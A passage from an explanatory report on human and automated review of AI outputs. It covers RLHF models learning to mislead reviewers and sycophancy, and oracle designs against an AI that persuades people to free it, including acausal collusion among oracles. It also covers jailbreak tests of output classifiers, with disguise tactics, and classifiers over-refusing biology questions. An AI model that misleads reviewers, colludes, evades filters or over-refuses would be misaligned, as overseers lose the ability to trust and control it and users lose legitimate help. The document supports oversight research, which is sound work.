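A reviewer differs from those participants in ways that should protect her. She knows that a machine wrote the answer, her job is to doubt it, and she can look up what it claims. Most of the participants' questions were about policy, where the correct answer can't simply be looked up. The AI's lead over human persuaders was a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, but this is weak evidence about specialists.

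The protection is weakest when a reviewer judges something outside her expertise, because then she can't tell true claims from false ones any better than the participants could. She may also have less reason to resist than a donor, because a donor gives up their own money, while releasing a bad answer usually has no immediate consequences for the reviewer.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring for elections, where people have time to reconsider, but much less so for review before distribution, because reviewers decide within minutes and can't withdraw a released answer when the effect wears off. Reviewers also read answers from the same system every day, and nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated exposure accumulate.

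A company can take some precautions without knowing how easily its reviewers are persuaded. It can have them read the answer instead of discussing it with the system that wrote it, and it can limit the answer's length. Each claim takes time to check, so reviewers will take more of a long answer on trust.

When a reviewer tests an answer by asking the system whether it is sure, a system that has learned to please people may abandon a correct answer. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models treat a request to reconsider as evidence that the first answer was wrong. The reviewer cannot tell whether the system has corrected a mistake or given in to pressure. A company that wants to allow such questions should first try them on answers it knows are correct and count how often the system abandons them.

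### Answers that only look right

Training a model on human approval can teach it to give in to users, even if it has no plan to deceive them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Mrinank Sharma and others of the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. Human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training towards those preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

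In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after the training. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had picked the right one of two answers to a question about a long passage. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

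For the reading task, the researchers rewarded the model with scores from a second model that imitated human ratings. They tried two scorers, one built from ratings of this task and one from general ratings of chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because the students judged programs mostly by a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers that people accepted before training | After training |
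|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, but people approved their answers more often. The readers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so less effort doesn't explain the higher approval. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote.

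A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on these numbers. They examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version, they add that they don't question the general idea that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

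The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary training does. They may still show what happens when a reward is badly flawed, since real people did judge the answers. In the original study, the researchers also trained models on true correctness instead of a substitute for human judgment, and these models misled people far less often. That comparison comes from the same project as the disputed results, so it needs repeating too, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on the experiment.

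### Why a gate's verdicts shouldn't train the system

The company in the original example produces 10,000 answers a day, 50 of them bad. Suppose 40 of the bad answers contain obvious errors and reviewers stop 95 per cent of these, while the other 10 contain subtle errors and reviewers stop 20 per cent of those. Reviewers then stop 38 + 2 = 40 bad answers, or 80 per cent, as in that example, and release 10.

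Now the company trains the system on the reviewers' verdicts until the obvious errors disappear. If the system learns to answer all 40 of those questions correctly, only the 10 subtle errors remain, and reviewers release 8 of them. But a system that can't answer a question correctly may learn to get it wrong in a way that reviewers don't notice. If 20 of the 40 obvious errors become subtle ones, the system will make 30 subtle errors a day, and reviewers will stop 6 and release 24.

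More than twice as many bad answers now reach users, but the company would think that things had improved because its reviewers reject only 6 bad answers a day, down from 40. Training on the reviewers' verdicts can keep at most two more bad answers a day from reaching users, since reviewers already stopped 38 of the 40 obvious errors. The training therefore lets more bad answers through overall if it makes more than one in sixteen of the obvious errors subtle.

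A company shouldn't use reviewers' verdicts to train the system they review. This rule has to cover informal selection as well. Engineers who choose between two versions of a model by how often reviewers approve its answers are also selecting for approval, though more weakly. So is a company that has the system retry after each rejection until something passes. If every attempt is bad and reviewers catch 80 per cent of bad attempts, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent.

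The rule has a serious drawback. Specialists spend 1,000 hours a day reading 10,000 answers, and their work produces a record of where the system goes wrong, which is the information a developer would most like to have. Without that record, the system may keep making the same 40 obvious errors, and the people who asked those questions will keep waiting for a usable answer.

A company can recover some of this value by paying for a separate set of judgments for training. It could check a small sample of answers against stronger evidence, such as laboratory tests or what happened to the patients, and train only on those results. The model would then not have been trained on the judgments of the people who review its outputs before release. This helps only to the extent that the training evidence catches errors the reviewers miss. If the people who supply the training judgments have the same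 blind spots as the reviewers, training the model to satisfy one group will also produce errors that get past the other.

### Throttling and resetting

Keeping verdicts out of training does not stop a system that already aims to persuade. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss two ways to limit such a system's opportunities to do so. Output throttling limits how much it can output, for example to "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Resetting returns it to an earlier saved state after each question, so it can't remember previous conversations.

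The persuasion experiments give throttling some support, since limiting the AI's length and speed removed its lead over the coached debaters. But it was still about as persuasive as they were, so most of its effect remained at 50 words a message. A one-word answer leaves almost no room for argument, but it also leaves out the calculation or references that a reviewer would use to check it. Severe throttling is therefore most useful when people can test the answer another way, such as by pouring a sample of concrete with the additive a system names.

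Resetting a system after every answer prevents it from learning, over hundreds of answers, that one reviewer trusts anything with a long list of references. It also prevents a single run of the system from spreading a plan over several answers. However, someone has to explain the background again with every question. Resetting also can't remove what the system learned in training, so if a company trains it on the reviewers' verdicts each month, it can still learn much of what the resets were meant to keep it from learning.

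### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turn these ideas into two designs. They assume the worst case, in which an AI of unlimited intelligence would earn the highest possible reward by escaping, and at least one possible answer would persuade people to let it out. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't give that answer because it has to choose from a list of answers that people have already judged safe.

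The length of the list limits how much the oracle can tell anyone. Number the answers from 1 to n. A reader who has the list needs only the number, and k binary digits can distinguish 2ᵏ numbers, so a list of 1,024 answers needs 10 digits, or 10 bits. The general limit follows from the standard definition of information. If the reader gives answer i a probability pᵢ beforehand, learning that it is the oracle's choice conveys log₂(1/pᵢ) bits, and the average over all the answers is

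H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

The logarithm's curve bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Therefore

H ≤ log₂(Σ pᵢ × 1/pᵢ) = log₂ n

The answers "yes", "no" and "undetermined" convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and they convey that much only when the reader considers all three equally likely. A 300-word answer in ordinary English carries perhaps 1,800 bits, based on Claude Shannon's rough estimate of one bit per letter. The limit applies only if the oracle can communicate solely through its choice of answer. If it could also choose the second within an hour when its answer arrived, it could convey almost 12 more bits, so the company should deliver every answer at a fixed time.

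Suppose chemists list 1,024 compounds that might treat a disease and ask the oracle which one to test first. Reviewers can examine every compound before the oracle answers, and its answer can't include an argument for setting it free. But even a one-bit answer can decide something important, such as whether to launch a missile. Before approving a list, reviewers should ask whether they would accept every item on it if an enemy were choosing from it.

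Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle's reward to depend on a single answer. For example, it might choose the share that will rise most in a week from a list of n companies. If its choice ranks r-th, its reward is (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for the best share and 0 for the worst. The episode then ends. For a vaguer question, such as which research project deserves money, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did.

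Splitting a large question between two oracles can get around a limit on message length. If 5 bits is the longest message that people are sure is safe, two oracles could each supply 5 bits and together identify one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 answers. But two harmless halves might form a dangerous message, and both oracles would gain if it set them free. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check and reward the first half before asking for the second, which is possible only if people can tell whether half an answer is right.

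### The counterfactual oracle

The other design lets the oracle give answers of any length but doesn't reward it for any answer that people read. Suppose a ministry wants to know what wheat will cost in three months. After the oracle answers, a random device triggers an "erasure event" with a small probability ε, say one in a hundred. In that case, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits three months, looks up the price and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the company shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then reads the answer.

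Write I for an indicator that equals 1 if an erasure event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S for the accuracy score. The oracle's reward is I × S, so its expected reward is

ε × (expected S when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − ε) × 0

A persuasive answer can affect only people who read it, and they read it only when the oracle's reward is already zero. The oracle therefore gains no reward by persuading them, even if it knows exactly how.

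An oracle can still gain by being right when nobody reads its answer. Let o be the oracle's answer, F the price of wheat and S = −(F − o)² its score, so that larger errors lower the score more. If F has mean m and variance v when the answer is unread, the expected score is −v − (m − o)². The oracle can't change m or v, because an unread answer has no effect on the price. It can only choose o, and its expected score is highest when o = m, its honest estimate.

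This estimate describes what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Investors reacted to the predictions, so a company that would have earned 6 without a forecast earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the published ones. For some purposes, estimating the outcome without the forecast is an advantage, because the oracle gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast, such as a prediction that a bank will fail.

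The design works only for answers that an automatic system can score, which are a small part of what goes through human review. Such a system could score a forecast of the wheat price, but not a political strategy or an explanation of how to switch a patient to methadone. The oracle also learns slowly. If ε is one in a hundred, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, and people don't get to read those 1,000. They can't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

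Two of the assumptions are hard to guarantee. The first is that the automatic scorer and the containment are secure. A participant in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, an online discussion, asks how anyone could secure them against a superintelligence. An oracle that could tamper with its score would not need to be accurate. The second assumption is that the oracle cares only about the reward from the current question. A reader commenting on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the designs, objects that this amounts to assuming the AI will "play nice". The author replies that people give the oracle its goal, so they can in theory build one that considers only the current episode. That reply holds for a system whose goal somebody wrote down, but it may not hold for one that acquired its aims through training.

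### When several oracles cooperate

Counterfactual oracles can also affect one another's predictions. If a bank and a ministry each ask one about wheat and each uses its own random device, the ministry's answer is usually public even when the bank's is erased. The bank's oracle therefore learns to predict a market that reacts to the ministry's oracle, and vice versa. Neither predicts a world without oracles, because both answers are erased together only ε² of the time, or once in 10,000 questions. One remedy is for everyone who asks related questions to use the same random draw, so that their oracles' answers are either all erased or all read.

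Another reader's comment on *Oracle paper* raises a stranger objection, which a shared draw doesn't answer. Suppose many oracles work in the same way, and any one could free the rest by persuading its readers. An oracle might reason that if it writes a manipulative answer, similar oracles have probably done the same. Its answer doesn't cause theirs, but it is evidence about them. An oracle that has already succeeded might then free this one and give it the maximum reward in the few moments before the shutdown. The formula for the expected reward omits this possibility because it assumes that an oracle always gets zero when people will read its answer.

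Whether the objection applies depends on how the oracle makes decisions. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes causal oracles, which consider only what their predictions cause and treat everything else as fixed, from acausal ones, which don't. A causal oracle would not write a manipulative answer merely because it was evidence about other oracles. But Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted designs safe at any level of intelligence, and the reward alone does not make an oracle reason causally. The objection matters much less for a company with one modest forecasting system, which has no similar oracles to rely on.

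## Can software do the vetting?

Human reviewers in the worked example spend 1,000 hours a day reading answers. Software could read the same answers in minutes, without errors caused by fatigue. A company could use it to block harmful answers automatically, to flag likely mistakes for a human reviewer, or to check mathematical proofs line by line. How much human work this saves depends on how precisely someone can describe a bad answer.

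### Output classifiers

An output classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless text. Few real examples of weapons instructions are available, so Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a model write them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content the classifier should allow or block. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A model that Anthropic hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests then writes questions of each kind, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known attacks, and Anthropic trains the classifier on the results. When a new danger appears, staff can change the list and generate new examples.

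One classifier checks the user's question and can block it before the model answers. Another checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user has already seen everything up to that point, so the classifier has to detect a harmful answer from its beginning. With a review gate, users see nothing until the answer is complete, so a company that already makes users wait for a human reviewer should run its classifier on the whole answer.

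Anthropic tested a prototype by paying people to attack it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got detailed answers to all ten with a single method. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the cause was a programming mistake that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. Engineers call this fault failing open, and it occurred even though the designers were trying hard to prevent leaks.

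The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical. Anthropic then built an improved version and, in 2026, a successor.

| System | Ordinary traffic refused | Added computing cost | Result against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | High | No single method answered all ten questions |
| 2025 improved version | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 23.7% | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks |
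| 2026 successor | 0.05% | About 1% | One serious breach in 198,000 attempts |

Without classifiers, the model blocked only 14 per cent of the automated attacks used to test the improved version. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rise of 0.38 points, measured on 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant. It also describes a public test in which 339 people attacked a guarded model for a week. The classifiers held for five days, but by the end four people had obtained answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them using a method that worked on forbidden questions in general.

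People also disguised questions and answers so that each looked harmless when a classifier read it separately. The successor therefore reads the question and the answer together. It first screens all traffic with a probe, a calculation that takes very little compute and uses the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. It then passes the suspicious traffic, about 5.5 per cent, to a larger classifier and combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

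In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the successor for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It uses much less computing power, which is easy to verify, but the other improvements are less certain. Attackers had made 13 serious breaches of the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The new design may also have contributed little to the lower refusal rate, since Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older one refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic.

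Even so, at a rate of 0.05 per cent, the classifiers would wrongly hold only five of 10,000 answers a day. Human reviewers in the worked example wrongly hold about 498, but they check for every kind of error. These classifiers detect only help with weapons, so they would release the fixed methadone ratio. A company could add rules about drug doses, but the classifier would then have to determine whether a dose was correct for each patient, which is much harder than recognising that an answer is about opioids.

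Some users can also face a very high refusal rate even when the average is low. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this happen on about 8 per cent of its tasks, while Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100 per cent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier reduced switches to the less capable model in biology by about 85 per cent. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to that model.

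Better training can't remove all of these false holds, because the same answer may help a vaccine researcher and someone who wants to build a weapon. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Neither a classifier nor a human reviewer can reliably identify who is asking from the conversation alone.

Anthropic had also planned to give weaker help with requests about developing frontier language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, it agreed to make the switch to another model visible, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported. Telling the user is much better, because a user who isn't told may rely on a deliberately weakened answer instead of looking elsewhere.

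### AI critics

A critic is a model that comments on another model's output to help a human reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained critics to find mistakes in code. On code containing real model errors, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63 per cent of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

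But the critics also invented bugs, which could lead a reviewer to reject good code or try to fix code that already worked. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Those critics and the models whose code they checked are now more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The division of work is still sensible, because it is often easier to confirm an error than to find it. If a critic flags a methadone ratio as too high for patients on large doses of morphine, the specialist can look that up in a minute. A critic could also help with omissions, which reviewers find especially hard to notice. In the police example, it could read the suspect's whole file and point out that the analysis left out the June report about a knife.

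The ratings and traffic lights in the more recent trial with ChatGPT-5.1 showed doctors that something might be wrong, but not what to look up. A critic that names a specific fault might help more, or it might lead doctors to look for faults that don't exist.

When the critic finds no errors, the reviewer may read less carefully, even though she can't tell whether it missed one. A company can reduce this risk by showing her the critic's comments only after she has recorded her own verdict. It should also measure how many planted errors the critic finds and how many errors it wrongly reports in answers known to be correct. People's preference for the critic's comments is weaker evidence of its accuracy, because a critic trained with human feedback, as OpenAI's were, may learn to write criticism that sounds convincing, just as other models may learn to write convincing answers.

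### Why a second model may miss the same errors

A critic adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. If there are three wrong options and each model picks one at random, they will agree a third of the time. The study found that models agree more often than that, and substantially more so when both are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture.

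Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, and two students who have never met may both choose it. But whatever the cause, a company that uses one model to check another risks having both make the same mistake. The panel of nine AI judges described earlier was equivalent to only about two independent ones.

The most accurate critic is therefore not always the best one. Suppose a strong critic from the same developer shares 60 per cent of the writer's errors and catches 90 per cent of the rest. It catches 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of the total. A weaker critic from another developer that shares only 30 per cent of the errors and catches 70 per cent of the rest finds 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a company could estimate the real ones by testing each critic on the writer's past mistakes.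 A general test would not show which critic catches more of that writer's errors.

Giving the second checker different evidence may work better than choosing a different model. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe, which reads the model's internal numbers, and external classifiers, which read the text, on about 7,000 attempted attacks. The scores of the probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, and more than a pair of external classifiers did. The researchers weighted the scores using the same data on which they measured the result, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but equal weights worked almost as well.

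A reviewer can apply the same principle without access to a model's internals. A critic model that reads only the answer has to rely on what it learned in training. If the reviewer also gives it the latest conversion tables for methadone, or a program that calculates doses for extreme cases, it can catch an error that it would otherwise have made too.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

In mathematics, software can check a proof without relying on another model's judgment. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its small central part, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a hostile AI system wrote the proof, and persuasive writing doesn't affect the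 result.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, assuming the kernel has no relevant bug and nobody has added the conclusion, or something equivalent, as an extra axiom. Software can list every axiom a proof uses, so a reviewer can quickly check for added ones.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose someone wants to prove that a range of doses is safe, but swaps the two limits and writes "every dose above 10 milligrams and below 5 milligrams is safe". The statement is true, because there are no such doses, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A formula that looks right to a mathematician may also mean something different in Lean because of Lean's conventions. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because the true answer is not a natural number.

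Some theorems' statements are harder to check than others. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic says that Claude, working largely on its own for 11 days, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. A reader with some knowledge of Lean can check the one-line statement in minutes without reading the proof. The statement of a theorem about fluid flow takes much longer to check because it depends on a series of technical definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change its meaning.

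The Navier–Stokes problem is of this kind. It asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution from an unreleased model, with a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

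If the Lean proof differs from the argument in the paper, the theorem is probably true, but no computer has checked the paper's argument. A company that releases a document with a Lean proof therefore needs someone to compare the two, in addition to confirming that the Lean file runs without errors.

It also matters who writes the formal statement. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers earlier results from 2026. People prepared the manuscripts with help from the model that had found the results, and that model then wrote the Lean proofs. If a model misinterprets a problem, the error may carry over into the formal statement, and the proof could then be a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A mathematician can prevent this by writing the formal statement before the model starts work, much as the pain specialist decides on a dose before she reads the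 answer.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups, each with a main result and sometimes alternative proofs or consequences. Most results took computing time equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

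By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's collection of AI-written maths papers had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. It had consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, about how to release the work. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the panel has not endorsed the findings.

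For the results without Lean proofs, OpenAI relied on its own checks before publication and on outside mathematicians afterwards. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a wrong sign that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's later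 report says that outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals. It also says that mathematicians have since seen corrections to other manuscripts whose errors had invalidated their conclusions.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4 per cent, but this counts only serious errors that someone found in the first day, when few people could have read many of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. An audit of a random sample of these would give a better estimate of the error rate.

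The wrong sign also shows how errors spread when one output relies on another. A reviewer might have checked every line of either of the two dependent manuscripts and still released it, because the mistake was in a different document. Lean would have caught the mistake if the formal proof had included the earlier result instead of assuming it.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. This would have been a sensible rule for a review gate, and delaying the others would have done little harm, since the problems had been unsolved for years. In OpenAI's defence, most errors in pure mathematics do little harm before someone corrects them, and publication brought in more expert readers than the company could have hired. Relying on readers to find errors after publication is much harder to defend when people will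 act on the answers immediately, as with drug doses.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not whether it credits earlier work, whether anyone can understand it, or whether publishing it could cause harm. Experts complained that two of the most exciting results in OpenAI's earlier set of ten used existing ideas without proper credit, Scientific American reported. One mathematician's colleague couldn't follow a manuscript from the October release about one of his favourite problems. And a correct proof that some fast method breaks a widely used encryption system would pass Lean's check, although a company might have good reason to hold it back.

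OpenAI was more cautious with a later result. On 26 October it announced that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it didn't publish the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists has the proof and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. This is ordinary review before release, and the usual drawback is that other mathematicians can neither use the result nor find mistakes in it until the committee decides.

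### What the impossibility results prove

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no filter can catch everything. They consider an untrusted language model with one filter on the questions it receives and another on its answers. Both filters work from outside the model, without full access to its internal structure.

Their main theorem is about filtering questions. It assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model, that there are many different innocent questions, and that the filter lets nearly all of them through. It also assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computing time to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers have proposed puzzles that seem to work this way, but nobody has proved that shortcuts are impossible. Under these assumptions, for some model and some source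 of harmful questions, no such filter can distinguish the harmful questions from the innocent ones.

Ball and colleagues justify the assumption about speed by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it. This argument does not always hold, because a filter that recognises bad answers might still be unable to write good ones. A company may also be willing to spend more on checking a dangerous answer than on producing it.

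Their theorem about answers also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, but it covers any efficient filter, even one with more computing power than the model. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. The proof constructs that standard of harm. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that a filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem is therefore about answers whose harm is very hard to work out, more like the redesigned world economy than the bulldozer.

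If a filter can't distinguish good answers from bad ones, it stops about the same share of each. In the notation of the worked example, d is about equal to f. To stop 80 per cent of these bad answers, a company would also have to stop about 80 per cent of the good ones. Under the theorem, a company can be safe by rejecting nearly everything, but it can't be both safe and useful with models of this kind.

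Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, which is correct if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model. Their result doesn't show that such filters fail on the models companies actually use, or that looking inside a model would be enough. Anthropic's probe uses a model's internal numbers, but the evidence that it works comes from tests rather than a theorem.

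Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in these proofs are contrived, but argue that weaknesses which once seemed artificial have later caused real damage. For example, people regarded a flaw in programs on the Ethereum network as a theoretical curiosity until a thief exploited it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. This is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but one example can't show how often theoretical weaknesses become practical ones.

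An older result concerns a much stronger kind of safety. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, final version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always tell whether running a program will harm people. They assume that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program a general-purpose computer can run, and that its input might be as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating this program in advance, which they argue is infeasible in theory and in practice.

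The result doesn't rule out software that, like a cautious human reviewer, holds back whatever it can't judge. Similarly, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can detect every computer virus without false alarms, but people still use virus scanners because they catch many of the viruses in circulation.

These theorems show that a filter must fail on some answer, but not how often it will fail. To find the failure rate, a company has to test the filter on real traffic, planted errors and deliberate attacks.

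A filter's worst case matters more when someone is looking for it. A system that makes innocent mistakes has no particular tendency to produce the rare answer that its filter can't assess, but an attacker, or a system trained to get past the filter, may produce that answer repeatedly. The block rate can therefore quickly fall below what a company measured last month once people discover a new weakness, so the company should keep testing its filters after they go into use.

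### Do the same limits apply to people?

Replacing the software with a human reviewer doesn't avoid these theorems. Most computer scientists believe people can't solve a problem that no computer can solve, so Alfonseca and colleagues' result probably applies to people too. The theorem about answers also seems to apply to a specialist who judges an answer only by reading it. She can't solve time-lock puzzles faster than a computer can, so she can't detect harm that such a puzzle hides from every efficient filter.

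A human reviewer may, however, have evidence that the filter in the theorem lacks. Ball and colleagues accept that sometimes the only way to judge an action's harm is to carry it out in the world. A specialist can do this on a small scale, by pouring a sample of concrete or giving a drug to animals before people. Software connected to a laboratory could order the same test, so the advantage comes from the testing rather than from the reviewer being human.

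A human reviewer also has more time than a filter that must keep up with a conversation. The theorem about questions applies only to filters that are much faster than the model. A company that holds an answer for a week can use far more computation to check it than the model used to write it. That could expose a disguise that only takes time to see through, but it wouldn't help with the answers in the other theorem, which even a more powerful filter can't judge. A reviewer can still hold any of those answers that she can't test on a small scale. If she does, she will sometimes hold a sound economic plan because she can't tell it from a disastrous one.

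## What happens when there are more answers than reviewers can read?

A specialist can hold back a dose she can't verify only if she has time to check it. The company in the worked example has just enough reviewers, because its 10,000 answers a day take 1,000 hours to read and its 167 reviewers can supply 1,002. If users ask twice as many questions, the company must leave half the answers unread, read each one in half the time, or make users wait.

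Call the number of outputs per day V, the reviewer time that each one needs L, and the reviewer time available C. Every output can get a proper review only if

V × L ≤ C

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) builds a theory of overloaded review on this inequality, mainly for patent offices, courts and scientific journals. The theory applies equally well to a review gate.

At 20,000 answers a day, 100 are bad. Reviewers who read half of the answers properly will see about 50 bad ones and stop 40. If the company releases the unread half, 60 bad answers reach users each day, up from 10. Doubling the number of questions has increased false releases sixfold. The company may not notice, because its reviewers still stop 40 bad answers a day and, as Naito points out, institutions respond only to the errors they catch.

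Reading every answer in three minutes instead of six would be better than this only if the hurried reviewers still caught more than 40 per cent of the bad ones. Research on patent examiners by Frakes and Wasserman, which Naito cites, gives some idea of how haste affects review. Examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

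A gate that holds every unapproved answer avoids both problems, but its queue grows by 10,000 answers a day. After a month the queue contains about 300,000 answers, and a new one has to wait another month to be reviewed. The pharmacist's patient will need advice from another source long before then.

### Do better answers mean less work?

Naito doubts that better AI systems will solve the problem by producing answers that are quicker to check, and divides L into three parts. Triage is working out whether a statement is, for example, a fact, an inference or an opinion, and so which standard to apply. Judgment is checking the statement against that standard. Response is whatever someone has to do next, such as writing a reasoned rejection or repairing a program. Greater accuracy mainly reduces the time spent on judgment, and it does so partly because people check less carefully.

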